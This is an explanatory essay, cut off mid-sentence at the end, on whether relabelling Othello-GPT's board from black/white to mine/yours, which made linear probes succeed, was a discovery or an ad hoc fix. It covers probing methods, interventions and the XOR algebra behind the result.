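# Relabelling a feature after a nonlinear probe result: discovery or ad hoc fix?

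## What does it mean to say that a network encodes a variable linearly?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its designers choose the kind of operations, and training on data sets the constants in them, called weights. Nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers represent, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. A standard tool is the probe, a small separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict some variable from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, mostly in studies that looked for variables such as syntactic category or sentence length inside language models.

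Sometimes the simplest kind of probe fails on a variable, then succeeds once the researcher describes the variable differently. The best-known case is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Such a success might be a discovery about how the network stores information, or it might be a way to protect the popular hypothesis that networks store information "linearly" from a test it had just failed. To tell which, we need a fairly exact idea of what "linearly" means.

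### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a separate activation for each token at each layer. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Such a list is a vector, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so we can talk about directions in that space.

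Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers do not replace the activation. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and at any later point it is a plain sum:

h = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

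Each layer's output comes from several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on one token at a time. These are the network's components, and their outputs add together.

### Labels and probes

A probe is trained to predict a label from the activation h that an input x produces in the network. The label is a function y(x) of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question or the year a named person was born. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, emphasise that the value of such a function depends only on the text, so the function exists whether or not any network does. The researcher works out y(x) for thousands of inputs, records the activations, and trains the probe on the pairs without changing the network's weights.

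A linear probe has the form

softmax(Wh).

W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in that answer's row and adds up the products. Many probes also add a constant to each score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, such a probe can only put one flat boundary through activation space and sort the points by which side they fall on.

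The usual nonlinear probe has one more step:

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)).

Here W₂ forms weighted sums, the function ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into scores. Replacing negative sums with zero lets the boundary bend, and with enough sums it can take almost any shape.

Suppose a small network controls a house's heating, and its activation has two entries, the indoor and outdoor temperatures. A linear probe can detect whether it is warmer inside than outside by subtracting the second entry from the first and checking whether the result is positive. But no linear probe can detect whether the two temperatures are within two degrees of each other. For indoor and outdoor readings of (20, 10), (15, 15) and (10, 20), the correct outputs are no, yes and no. Because (15, 15) is halfway between the other two points, any weighted sum gives it the average of their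 scores, so a linear probe that outputs "no" for both of them must also output "no" for (15, 15). A nonlinear probe can add ReLU(indoor − outdoor) and ReLU(outdoor − indoor) to get the size of the gap, then check whether it is at most two.

According to Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, researchers often take a probe's good performance as a sign that the information is present and readable, and poor performance as a sign that it is missing or not in a usable form. When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the natural conclusion is that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly.

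That verdict depends on the nonlinear probe's success, which may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network encodes. Belinkov describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave probes random labels that a probe could get right only by memorising them. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, so a nonlinear probe's high score can reflect memorisation of surface patterns. Pimentel and colleagues, also in Belinkov's review, argue by contrast that the most complex probe is the right one for estimating how much information the representation contains about a property. Both positions seem defensible because they concern different questions. A powerful probe estimates whether the information is present at all, while a linear probe tests whether it is present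 in one particular format, and the hypothesis at issue is about the format.

### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the label can be read from the activation, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. For example, the later layers of the heating network might switch the boiler on whenever the indoor temperature is below 18 degrees and ignore the outdoor temperature. A linear probe would still recover the outdoor temperature perfectly.

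This happens outside toy examples too. Belinkov reports an experiment he co-authored in which a linguistic property had the same value in every training example. Learning a property that never varies doesn't help a network with its task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the network's representations. Different probes can also reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, and accuracy alone gives no way to choose between them.

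The test of use is an intervention: change the activation in the middle of a run and see whether the output changes as the proposed interpretation predicts. In the heating network, overwriting an indoor reading of 20 with 10 turns the boiler on, while overwriting the outdoor reading does nothing. In a real network the researcher typically adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation,

h′ = h + αv,

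and lets the remaining layers run on h′. Another version, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found and measures how behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites its main finding, that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

A linear probe can predict a variable accurately even when changing the activation along the probe's direction does not steer the model. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of people from the twentieth century. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares, which minimises prediction error, and others by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. They then tested each probe's direction by transplant. For example, they ran the model on someone from the 1920s, replaced the activation's component along that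 direction with its value for someone from the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The least-squares probe had a much lower reading error than the best-steering ridge probe (0.067 against 0.25), but the error after transplanting along its direction was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Transplanting along the ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction optimised for steering from the start reduced it to 6.4.

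The formula for the probe's weights explains why. Along each principal direction of the data, least squares sets the weight to the covariance with the label divided by the variance along that direction. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, the divisor is close to zero, and a weak chance correlation gets a very large weight. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. Emneby and colleagues measured reading error on the same 8,000 prompts they used for fitting, so overfitting could explain the split there. But they found the same split in a small transformer for which they could list every input up to a fixed length, so there was no sampling noise to fit. In that transformer, the least-squares probe read the variable about forty times more accurately than the ridge probe, but interventions with it were about a hundred times less accurate.

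### The hypothesis, strong and weak

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the version that most later work cites, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. The features can be, and almost certainly are, complicated nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from the features' values to the activation has to be linear.

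Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings of the claim that features are directions, which people had been conflating. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding many linear features does not show that a network has no other kind.

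"Linear" is also ambiguous in a second way, because it can describe how a network stores a feature or how a probe reads it. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each feature's value. The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that best reads it. To avoid interference, the probe's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features, but it need not match the storage direction of its own. They also prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If at most k features are active at once, a network can store them linearly, for some nonlinear method to recover, in a number of dimensions that grows roughly in proportion to k. For linear probes to recover them, the number has to grow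 nearly with the square of k. So a linear probe can in principle fail on a feature that has its own direction, because too many other features interfere.

Part of the hypothesis's appeal is that it would be natural. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that most of the computation in a network consists of linear operations, and that a typical layer begins with one, so the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. The larger attraction is practical. The residual stream is a sum, and a weighted sum of a sum splits into pieces. If w is the row of weights that gives a probe's score for some answer, then

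w·h = w·(embedding) + w·(output of layer 1) + w·(output of layer 2) + …

With a linear readout, each component contributes its own share of the score, so a researcher can trace where in the network the information came from. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give this as the reason the hypothesis interests people who want to reverse-engineer networks. A nonlinear readout can't be divided up this way. In the earlier example, the readout is the size of the gap between two temperatures. If one component raises the difference by five degrees and another lowers it by five, each alone would produce a gap of five, but together they produce none, so there is no sensible way to say how much of the result belongs to either.

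John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, accepts that the stream is a sum of contributions but points out that each later contribution depends nonlinearly on the stream before it. Adding a vector at an early layer therefore changes everything downstream in ways one cannot predict from the sum alone. The sum describes the stream exactly at a single point in the network, but researchers have to test whether adding a direction there will steer the output.

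### The researcher picks the label

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. They argue that whether the hypothesis is true is not yet a well-defined question. In their formulation, a claim of linear encoding must specify a model, a place in the model, a label and a dataset. The label is linearly represented there if some linear probe predicts it on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the network uses the representation is separate and requires an intervention to test.

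The answer can change if any of the four changes. For the data, Lee and colleagues cite a well-known set of word vectors that scored 75% on a test of linear analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger test of the same kind. For the label, they observe that two studies of "gender" in language models examined different things. One looked at pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and the other looked at gender bias in whole sentences about nurses.

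Unlike the model, the layer and the data, which a researcher can identify directly, the label is a guess about which distinctions the network draws. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, for trained networks generally, someone has to propose which property of the input to look for before anyone can estimate a feature's direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already remarked in passing that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

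This makes a failed linear probe hard to interpret. Somebody who tested the heating network only for "within two degrees of each other" would find that a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, and would report a nonlinear encoding, even though the activation encodes both temperatures linearly. In the Othello network, linear probes did badly when the labels gave each disc's colour and very well when they gave whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. The first result could have meant that the network encodes the board nonlinearly or that colour was the wrong variable to probe for, and the failed probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

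## What did the Othello experiments find before and after the relabelling?

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. The discs are black on one side and white on the other, and the game starts with two of each colour in the centre. Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc of their own colour on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips all the trapped discs to their own colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player has one, after at most 60 moves. Whoever has more discs wins.

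Discs never leave the board, so a list of the moves is enough to tell which squares are occupied. Working out a disc's current colour more or less requires replaying the game, because a disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move several squares away. The rules also treat the two sides alike, so flipping every disc on the board would turn black's legal moves into white's.

### The network

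Language models learn by predicting the next word, and researchers disagreed about whether they only memorise which words tend to follow which, or also form an internal model of the process that produced the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, where that process is simple and fully known. A written record of a game lists the moves but not the board, so if a network trained on such records represented the board, it must have worked it out from the moves.

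Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and activations of 512 numbers. It has 25.3 million weights, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which analyses the same network. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict the next move. They gave it neither the rules nor the layout of the board, and the tokens don't indicate colour, so "A4" is the same token whether black or white plays there.

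Since the training games were random, the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, even though a quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data.

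### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. They labelled each square as black, white or empty, and we will call these absolute labels. For each layer, they trained a linear probe and a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer to predict these labels from the activation, and they measured the errors on positions not used to train the probes.

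The linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that was lowest at the third layer (20.4%) and rose to 23.1% by the last. The nonlinear probes improved steadily through the network, from an error rate of 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. When the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times with different random seeds, the error rates varied by about a tenth of a percentage point at most, so chance could not explain the gap between the two kinds of probe.

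As we saw in the first section, a flexible probe may compute a feature itself rather than read it from the activations. That was a particular concern here because anyone who has the list of moves can compute the board, so a powerful enough probe could do the same with any activations that preserve the moves. Li and colleagues checked this by training probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. Linear probes on that copy had error rates of 27% to 29%, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better, at 25% to 26%. So the nonlinear probe could not compute the board from raw move information, and training must have added something to the activations that made the board much easier to recover. For linear probes, though, training the network lowered the error rate by only about five to eight percentage points.

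The check against an untrained network does not rule out that the nonlinear probe does some of the computing itself. The trained network might do nearly all of it and store its results in some other form, with the probe supplying a short last step. The probe could then fail on an untrained network, which has no such results to build on.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses what the nonlinear probe reads. Suppose E6 holds a white disc, and the researchers want the network to continue as if the disc were black. They run the probe on the activation h and compute the error L between the probe's output and the board they want. When training a probe, one reduces such an error by adjusting the probe's weights. Here they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activation:

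h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h.

The gradient ∂L/∂h is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. After enough steps against the gradient, the probe classifies E6 as black.

One such edit was usually not enough, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. In one example from the paper, the researchers flipped C4 at the fifth layer and the next layer flipped it back. They therefore repeated the edit after each later layer, and got the best results when they started at the fourth layer.

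If the network uses the board, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the edited board. For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors, because it was still predicting moves for the original board. The edits reduced the average to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the edits reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. Nothing like those boards can have appeared in the network's training data, so it must have been applying something close to the rules of the game to the edited position.

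The researchers also edited one square at a time to map which squares mattered to a given prediction. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the predicted move legal.

These results were strong evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board and uses it. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", and many readers found that credible. Nanda's March 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes two explanations that seemed possible at the time. Either the network stored the board nonlinearly and its later layers could use that representation directly, or it stored some simpler variables linearly and the probe computed the board from them. Nanda leaned towards the second, but he took the success of the edits as moderate evidence for the first.

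The edits showed that the network uses the information but not what format it is stored in, so in hindsight they could not be used to distinguish between these explanations. The gradient is a vector, recalculated for each position, that points in the direction where a small change would most affect the probe's output. If the probe computes its output partly from some simpler, linearly stored variable, then following the gradient changes that variable, even if nobody knows what it is.

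Nanda reports that Chris Olah, one of the main proponents of the linear representation hypothesis, predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Nanda heard about their discussion second-hand, and only after his own experiments. In his account, Olah predicted the format of the representation but not which variable the network stored.

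### A neuron that changed its meaning every move

Nanda spent about 20 hours on the project and began by looking for parts of the network that he could understand one at a time, not by trying different labels. He took a 30-move game and changed only the last move, which made the square C0 go from legal to illegal. (Nanda numbers the rows from zero.) He then ran the network on both versions and copied the values of single neurons from the first run into the second to see which would make C0 look legal again. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of the difference.

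Nanda ran the network on 50 games and took the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. The neuron did not consistently favour odd or even moves across games, but it did alternate within a game. Nanda then reversed all the colours on every other move, averaged the positions again, and found that the neuron responded when the opponent had a disc on D1 and the player to move had one on E2.

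The colours this neuron responds to swap every turn, but its meaning is constant if we describe the discs by owner: the opponent has D1 and the player to move has E2. If C0 is also empty, the player can capture D1 by moving there. So the neuron detects one condition that makes C0 legal, which explains why copying it made C0 look legal. Nearly all of the neuron's high activations came from positions with this pattern, but many positions with the pattern produced negative activations, so something else must also affect it.

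A few other neurons also made sense only with the colours reversed on alternate moves. Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed because the game is turn-based and the network did not need to represent black and white as such. A probe trained on both players' turns would then be fitted to a code that reversed from one move to the next.

Nanda tested this guess with the original labels of black, white and empty. He trained one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own positions. Splitting the data this way should not have helped much if colour itself were stored nonlinearly. The black-to-move probe also worked on positions with white to move once he swapped its "black" and "white" outputs, though less well on the corner squares. The two probes' directions were almost exact negatives of each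 other.

The first result shows that a linear probe can read colour once the turn is fixed. That alone would be consistent with a network that has two unrelated codes for the board, one for each player's turn. The transfer result makes this unlikely, because it shows that both turns use nearly the same directions with the signs reversed. "Mine or yours" is the natural name for a variable that behaves this way. Nanda first thought in terms of the "next" and "previous" player, and credits Olah with the simpler wording.

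Nanda acknowledges that his task was somewhat easier than the original one, because he left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves oddly. He also trained the probes only on the sixth layer, though they worked well at the fourth too.

He suggested that the nonlinear probe had been computing the exclusive or (XOR) of two linearly stored facts, whose turn it is and who owns the disc. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and no linear probe can compute it.

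The post's evidence from interventions was more limited. Nanda had no systematic benchmark for them and called this the weakest part of the work. To flip a disc, he reversed the sign of the activation's component along that square's "mine" direction, usually just once, after layer 4. In the first few games he tried, the model's predictions changed correctly for moves that the flip made legal or illegal, but some cases needed a larger change or an earlier layer. Newly legal moves tended to get lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along.

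### The systematic comparison

Nanda and colleagues supplied one later in 2023. Wattenberg, who had expected a nonlinear representation, was now a co-author, and Andrew Lee ran the experiments. They trained a single set of linear probes on the original Othello-GPT, using both players' turns. The labels were relative, with each square marked as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move. A black disc therefore counts as mine on black's turn and yours on white's. They tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The best accuracies at any layer were as follows.

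| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (black, white, empty) | Linear | 75.0% |
| Absolute (black, white, empty) | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Relative (mine, yours, empty) | Linear | 99.6% |

The 75% accuracy overstates how well the linear probe with absolute labels could tell which side a disc belonged to. Both sets of labels include "empty", and empty squares are easy to identify. By the end of the first layer's attention step, a linear probe could already tell them apart from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Averaged over a full game, a little under half of the squares are empty. If the probe gets all of those right, it needs to get only about 53% of the discs right to reach 75% overall, and guessing would get 50%. Relabelling therefore took the linear probe from near chance to almost perfect at telling which side a disc belonged to.

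The linear probe with relative labels also beat the nonlinear probe with absolute labels at every layer, even though the nonlinear probe was more flexible. This fits the idea that the nonlinear probe had an extra step to learn.

Nanda and colleagues got a baseline score of 61.8% without using the network, by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. Their other baseline, linear probes on an untrained network, is harder to interpret. It scored between 34% and 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty", while the equivalent probes in the original study were right more than 70% of the time. The main comparison doesn't depend on this baseline, because all three rows of the table come from the trained network.

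Next they repeated the board-editing test on 1,000 cases, counting errors the same way. They added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for the chosen square and label to the activation at each layer, instead of using gradient descent through a nonlinear probe.

For flipping a disc, the average number of errors was 2.72 with no edit, 0.12 with the original nonlinear edit and 0.10 with the added vector. The later study also tested "erasing" a disc by pushing its square towards empty, which the original study had not tried. The averages were 2.73 with no edit, 0.11 with the nonlinear edit and 0.02 with the added vector.

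The two methods are about equally good for flipping, but the linear edit is much simpler, which favours the linear account. The gradient is recalculated for every position and can adapt to anything else on the board, whereas the vector for "E6 is mine" is the same in every game and on every turn. Adding this vector makes the network treat E6 as black when black is to move and as white when white is to move. No fixed vector for "E6 is black" could do this, because it would have to point in opposite directions on alternate turns. An accurate linear probe can still be useless for steering, as we saw with birth years in Llama-2-7B, so the relative labels could have failed this test.

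Editing a single layer once was often not enough here either. The error rate depended on how many layers the researchers edited and which ones. They suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may partly correct for the edit.

The network's attention heads provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe, because one can see directly where each head attends. Some heads in Othello-GPT attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others attend only to the opponent's moves. Each head switches between the odd and even moves of the game as the turn changes, whereas a head that tracked black's moves would always attend to the odd ones. Nanda had noticed such heads early in his investigation, before he thought of changing the labels, but had not understood what they meant.

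### A replication with new networks

Both of Nanda's studies examined the network that Li and colleagues had trained, so the relative code could have been an accident of that one training run. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks on random games. In one with 8 layers and 8 heads, like the original, linear probes with absolute labels were right about 75% of the time at every layer. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. Heads that attend only to one player's moves also appeared again, and they made up nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers.

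Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and a single head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes recovered much of the board from it in terms of mine and yours. The relative code therefore doesn't depend on a deep network or one particular training run. But all these networks were trained on the same kind of data, in which the turn nearly always alternates, so the replication doesn't show whether the code would persist if that pattern changed.

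Their interventions had more mixed results. They chose a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on one of them, and edited the activation at a single layer so that the probe would decode the board produced by the other move. They checked whether the network's output then resembled its output for that other move. Averaged over 50 games, this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect at the last two layers, although the probes were about as accurate there as anywhere. In the one-layer networks, too, probes could decode the board, but editing the activations didn't change the predictions.

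The authors think edits to the last two layers come too late, because the network has worked out the board by the middle layers and has already used it to choose a move. They suspect that it relies on simpler cues late in the game, where Nanda and colleagues had also found signs of shortcuts. So the 99.5% accuracy shows where the relative labels can be read, but the network uses them only in some layers and in some phases of the game.

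### What happened to the original finding

Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, and as far as the measurements go, this is right. Nobody got a linear probe for black and white to work on both players' turns at once. Later studies reproduced this failure, and Pranjal Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that such a probe is less accurate than a baseline that labels each disc by who placed it and ignores every flip. The nonlinear probe's success also stands, as does the evidence that the network computes the board and uses it to predict moves. Whether an encoding is linear depends on the label, so the same activations can encode colour nonlinearly and ownership linearly.

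The failure of linear probes to read the colours turned out not to show that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. That inference assumed that any linear representation of the board would be in terms of black and white. The assumption is easy to make without noticing, because people who watch a game see black and white discs. But Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player to move.

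Many researchers drew a broader conclusion from the result. Nanda considered it moderate evidence that networks in general represent features linearly, and stressed that the experiment could have produced evidence against this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah mentions "the Li-Nanda exchange" as familiar evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. But finding a linear description of the board supports that hypothesis only if the network actually uses ownership as a variable and can do without colour.

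Nanda and colleagues were less sure that this distinction can always be drawn, and they give an example contributed by Wattenberg. In it, a network that predicts the motion of physical objects needs the squared distance between two objects to calculate the gravitational force between them, and researchers find a neuron whose value is exactly that squared distance. The researchers could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law makes the second description seem natural, but the neuron's values are the same under both. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

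## How does relabelling make a nonlinear result linear, and can it always do so?

In Othello the relabelling works because colour, ownership and turn are tied together, so that any two of them determine the third. Take a single square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. On black's turn my discs are the black ones, so c equals m. On white's turn my discs are the white ones, so c equals −m. One formula covers both cases:

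c = m·t.

Now suppose that the network stores ownership along one direction, u, and the turn along another, v:

h = m·u + t·v.

A real activation in Othello-GPT also encodes the other 63 squares and much else, but these two terms are enough to reproduce the main probe results. The directions u and v don't have to be perpendicular, as long as they don't lie along the same line. There are four possible cases.

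| Disc | To move | m | t | Activation h | Colour c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | u + v | +1 (black) |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | u − v | −1 (white) |
| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −u + v | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | −u − v | +1 (black) |

The four activations are the corners of a parallelogram centred on zero. The two "mine" corners are at the ends of one side and the two "yours" corners are at the ends of the opposite side, so a straight line can run between them. To build the probe, choose weights w for which w·u = 1 and w·v = 0, which is always possible when u and v are independent. Then

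w·h = m·(w·u) + t·(w·v) = m,

and the probe reads ownership exactly.

The two black corners, u + v and −u − v, are diagonally opposite each other, and so are the two white ones. A linear probe gives each corner a score w·h + b, where b is a constant. The two black corners add up to zero, so their scores average b, and the same is true of the two white corners. To separate the colours, a probe would need both black scores above zero and both white scores below it, and then the averages could not be equal. So no linear probe can read colour from h. This is the XOR problem, because a disc is white when exactly one of "mine" and "black to move" is true.

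The difficulty disappears when the turn is fixed, because colour then equals ownership (t = +1) or its reverse (t = −1). This is why Nanda's separate probes for odd and even moves worked, and why their directions were almost exact negatives of each other.

A nonlinear probe can handle both turns at once with only two hidden units:

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

Since m and t are both weighted sums of the entries of h, so is m + t, and the probe's first layer can compute it. When m and t agree, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the total is +1. When they disagree, both units output 0 and the total is −1. The same two units also work for empty squares if m is 0 there, since the formula then gives 0, halfway between the values for black and white.

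Nanda conjectured that the original nonlinear probe had learned an XOR, and this is one way to compute it. He considered taking one of those probes apart to see how it worked, but it "seemed like a pain", so the conjecture rests on the XOR's inputs being available. A network can easily compute at least one of them, whose turn it is. Othello-GPT receives a vector for each move and another for the move's position in the game, and Nanda suggested subtracting the average vector for odd positions from the average for even ones to get an "I am playing white" direction.

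Relabelling moves the multiplication in c = m·t from the probe to the researcher's code. With absolute labels, the probe has to multiply m by t. With relative labels, the code multiplies c by t while preparing the training data, and the probe only has to read off the result. This isn't cheating in itself, because the linear representation hypothesis allows for complicated features, and working out either version of the board from a list of moves takes far more than one multiplication. But a researcher can perform any nonlinear step before training the probe, and the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much work went into the label.

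### Why the failed probes scored 75%

The same algebra gives a rough estimate of how badly a linear probe should do with absolute labels. A linear probe that fails on XOR can still get three of the four corners right. For example, it could answer "black" only when m + t is greater than 1, which is wrong only for your disc on white's turn. If the four cases were equally common, this rule would get 75% of discs right. The actual probes also got 75%, but that was of all squares, so the match is a coincidence. About 47% of squares are empty, judging by the error rate that Li and colleagues give for always answering "empty". With those squares right as well, the three-corner rule would score about 87% on the whole board.

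The trained probes did much worse than that because training minimises cross-entropy rather than maximising the number of correct answers. For each example, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. Confident mistakes add a lot to this loss, and the three-corner rule makes one. If the score is m + t − 1, the four corners get scores of 1, −1, −1 and −3, and the rule is wrong at the −3 corner, which is the furthest from the boundary. The average loss is 1.00, whereas a probe that gives every disc a 50% chance of being black has an average loss of only 0.69.

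No linear probe can improve on that 0.69 if the data are balanced. Start with all the weights at zero and ask which way the loss slopes. For this kind of probe the slope is −½ times the average of c·h, and

c·h = m·t·(m·u + t·v) = t·u + m·v,

because m² and t² are both 1. If each side is to move half the time, and discs are mine half the time, then t and m both average zero and so does c·h. The slope is therefore zero. The cross-entropy of a linear probe is a convex function of its weights, with no separate valleys, so a flat point is the lowest point. Training pushes the weights for colour towards zero, and the probe is left guessing.

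On the whole board, this predicts an accuracy of about 73.5%, from getting all the empty squares right (47% of the total) and half of the remaining 53%. The best measured accuracy was 75.0%.

The small difference probably arises because discs aren't "mine" exactly half the time. A player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one, and each flipped disc changes the lead by two because one side gains it and the other loses it. Each move therefore swings the lead by at least three discs, and the opponent's reply swings it back by about as much. Averaged over a game, the player who has just moved is ahead by at least about 1.5 discs. With the average of 34 discs on the board, guessing that every disc belongs to that player would be right at least 52% of the time. A linear probe can make this guess because the turn is linear, which raises the predicted accuracy to about 74.7%,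 or slightly more if a typical move flips two discs.

The account does not explain the original study's probes as well. Those probes reached 79.6% accuracy at their best layer. If they classified all the empty squares correctly, they also classified about 61% of the discs correctly, so they must have used something in the activations besides m and t.

The derivation also depends on leaving a third term, c·z, out of h. If a network added this term, with its own direction z, a linear probe could read colour. A network can store a variable even when it follows from others the network already has. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT does this with flips. A linear probe can tell which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100. (The F1 score combines the share of actual flips that the probe detects with the share of its positive answers that are correct.) The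 network also uses this redundant variable. When they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activation, the average number of errors, judged against a board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

Colour could have been redundant in the same way, but the failure of the linear probes is evidence that it isn't. One reason might be the space it would take up. By Nanda's estimate, ownership and emptiness already use about 128 of the activation's 512 dimensions. Colour would take up to 64 more, though ownership and turn already imply it and the network doesn't need it to predict legal moves.

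### Editing the turn

The formula for h and Nanda's conjecture both treat the turn as a separate, linearly stored variable. Baldwin tested this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* by training a new network with the same architecture on 5 million random games, then training linear probes to predict which colour would move next. This is slightly harder than counting moves, because a pass lets the other player move twice in a row. The probes were right more than 99% of the time. The directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were nearly opposite, as one would expect if the network stores a single variable t along a single direction.

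In one example with white to move, Baldwin added the "black to play" direction to the activation after the first layer. If h = m·u + t·v described the whole computation, this would reverse t and leave every m unchanged. The network's predictions shouldn't change either, since ownership alone determines which moves are legal.

Right after the edit, the board probes showed no change to the board, but over the next few layers their output changed to match the new player. The network then predicted black's moves, nearly all of them correctly, though it rated two illegal moves as highly as the legal ones. The rebuilt board also contained mistakes, so the ownership of the pieces was not exactly reversed.

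The network therefore uses the turn to work out ownership. This makes sense because the list of moves doesn't label any move as "mine", and whether an earlier move was mine depends on who is playing now. The edit worked best after the first layer. Later edits needed a larger push, presumably because the network had already computed more of the board, but even an edit after the third layer gave a fairly coherent result. The edit mostly failed in the first several moves of a game.

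This supports the XOR account, since the second variable exists, has its own direction and affects what the network does. But m and t are separate only in the sense that one can read or change them separately at a given layer. Later layers use t to recompute m, so changing t early on also affects m later. Baldwin's experiment didn't involve the original nonlinear probe, so it doesn't show what that probe did with the two variables.

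If the network had first worked out a complete board in black and white and then multiplied each disc by t, changing t before the multiplication would have reversed every disc cleanly. The reversal was imperfect, which suggests that the turn enters the computation at several points. The mistakes could also be a side effect of the edit, since adding a large vector can produce activations that never occur in normal play.

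### The algebra runs both ways

Multiply both sides of c = m·t by t. Because t² is 1, the result is

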